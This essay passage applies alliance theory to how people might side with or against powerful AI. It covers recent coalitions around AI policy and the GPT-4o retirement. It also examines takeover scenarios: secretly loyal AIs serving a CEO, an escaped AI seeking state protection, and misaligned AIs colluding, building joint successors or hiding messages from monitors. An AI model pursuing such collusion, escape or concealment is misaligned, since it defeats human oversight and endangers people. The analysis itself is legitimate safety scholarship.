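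A person may not know whom she is helping. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of a fictional AI company uses one AI system to make the company's later systems secretly loyal to him. He needs a few employees to give him access to computers and databases, so he tells them he is investigating insider threats, and they believe they are protecting the company. He ends up secretly controlling the government. Members of the project estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will become dictator with the help of AI, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

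The scenario assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, and that nobody can confidently check what those goals are. Its writers acknowledge a tension between these assumptions. They also note that, from the outside, the plot would look basically identical to one in which the AI was using the chief executive and would later turn on him. Even he could not be sure which was happening, so an employee who joined him for a share of the power might be joining the AI.

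Siding with a government raises a different difficulty, because opposing a foreign rival can mean strengthening an AI at home. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. An American official who rushed to deploy an AI for this reason would be balancing against China while making an AI takeover more likely. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry. If they are right, the official might be balancing against a threat that companies had exaggerated.

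Many people would not clearly take a side. Walt lists several responses between bandwagoning and balancing, including free-riding, passive noncooperation and tacit opposition, and compares them to the ways peasants quietly frustrate more powerful people. An employee who uses an AI all day because her job requires it, but reports its mistakes to a regulator, is both helping and opposing it.

### How people lined up in 2025 and 2026

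In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. This mix fits Van Dyke's finding that broad threats bring different movements together. But the signatories were opposing AI companies' plans to build a superintelligence that did not yet exist, and most of them gave up very little by signing.

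The clearest case of people siding with an AI system concerned GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

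These users took a model's side against its maker. Neither Walt's theory nor Schweller's would have predicted their loyalty, because they were not joining the model for its strength or for a share of any gains. But GPT-4o was not seeking power, and many of the protesters were just customers who wanted a product back. We cannot tell how many would have defended it if it had been dangerous.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, so ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the letter. The signatories explained that competition discourages each company and country from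 slowing down alone, which is a version of Olson's problem. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Ghana's senior officers had needed similar common knowledge before they could remove Acheampong.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories were therefore not rebelling against their employers. A firm that supports limits on every firm can hope to keep its position relative to the others, so we cannot infer from its support whether it would give up an advantage to stop a dangerous AI.

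Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). President Trump played down such calls, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that whoever wins AI wins. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the proposals "regulatory capture", which usually means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This was a dispute between companies and a government over how fast to build AI. Amodei's supporters could say they were opposing a dangerous technology, while Trump's supporters could say they were opposing China.

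On AI, voters in the congressional elections of November 2026 were choosing policies towards companies, and nobody on the ballot proposed to help an AI escape human control. Candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, whose donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed some candidates who wanted stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported AI safeguards. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

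Pollsters do not seem to have asked people directly whether they would support an AI against human authorities. The closest questions are about giving AI lawful power or rights. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm, though some may have said so because they had a low opinion of politicians. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 38 per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. A person could consistently hold both views, and we can't infer from either what that person would do if an AI defied a court.

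Most of these camps formed over companies and policy, when no AI was openly seeking control. Their members had no reason to fear an AI's revenge or hope for its favour. Bannon and Rice could sign the same statement partly because neither had received a separate offer from an AI.

### AIs against people, or mixed camps

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the hope that people could control several powerful AIs by playing them off against each other. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AIs that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The hope is based on the idea that AIs whose goals differ from ours would probably have goals that differ from one another's too, so each might gain by exposing the rest. The essay begins with some familiar objections. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict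 the others and cooperate without communicating. They might inspect one another's code and agree to build a joint successor that would pursue a weighted mixture of their goals. They might also hide messages in ordinary text if people were watching their conversations.

The essay's own, simpler argument is that strong parties can often negotiate with each other faster than weak parties can negotiate with anyone, so the bargain the strong reach tends to leave the weak out. In its main example, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations meet each other much more often than they meet him. They work out what he is doing, the nation he wanted to trap makes the other a better offer, and they exploit the tribe together.

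Similarly, in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African ruler taking part.

However, European rivals did not always ally. In the 1750s Britain and France fought each other in North America, each with Indigenous allies, even though the two governments had far more practice dealing with each other than with Indigenous nations. Fast communication helps rivals find a bargain that both prefer to fighting, but it does not ensure that such a bargain exists or that they will keep it. The argument that AIs would ally therefore assumes that they could bargain with one another much better than with us, divide the gains, and trust the division to last. It also assumes that nearly all of the strongest AIs would be misaligned.

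The opposing view is that conflicts will be between mixed groups of people and AIs. AIs will have different aims, as people do, so they have no special reason to form one camp. People are also divided and will compete for AI allies. An AI that escaped from an American company might find protection in North Korea, for example. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send governments with little to lose its source code, engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. According to a reply published beneath *A Common-Sense Case*, AIs partly aligned with human interests would form a coalition around people, and misaligned AIs would then combine against it out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did.

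This view assumes that AIs differ from one another about as much as they differ from us, and that people still have something an AI needs. Christia's minimum winning coalition helps show why the second assumption matters. Suppose AIs A and B have 40 and 35 per cent of total strength, and people have the other 25 per cent and act together. If the winners again share the gains in proportion to their strength, B would get 47 per cent by allying with A but 58 per cent by allying with people. People would get 38 per cent with A but 42 per cent with B. B and the people would therefore ally against A.

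Now suppose three AIs have 32 per cent each and people have only 4 per cent. Any two AIs can win together, but no AI can win with people as its only ally. Including people would only divide the gains among more parties, so the AIs have no reason to do it. The tribe is in this position once the two nations know the land as well as the tribe does.

A conspiracy among AIs would still be at risk from informers. If ten AIs took part and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of telling people about it, the chance that at least one would tell would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But if the AIs reasoned so similarly that either all or none would inform, the chance would be only 5 per cent. Copies of a single model are more likely to reason this similarly than models from rival companies are.

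An AI that informed on the others would also have to convince people, who might be unable to tell which AI was lying. It would also need a reason to prefer their offer. People have an advantage here because they can make lawful deals that courts will enforce, while AIs that planned to break the law together would have to trust each other. The AIs might solve this problem by arranging for each to keep enough power after the takeover to defend its share.

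In a mixed conflict, a person can balance and side with an AI at the same time. Someone who helps B against A, the strongest AI, is balancing, but is also helping an AI that may later be too strong to restrain. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, offered Britain's help to Stalin on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Their alliance defeated Germany, but Poland, whose independence Britain had gone to war to defend, spent the next four decades under Soviet domination.
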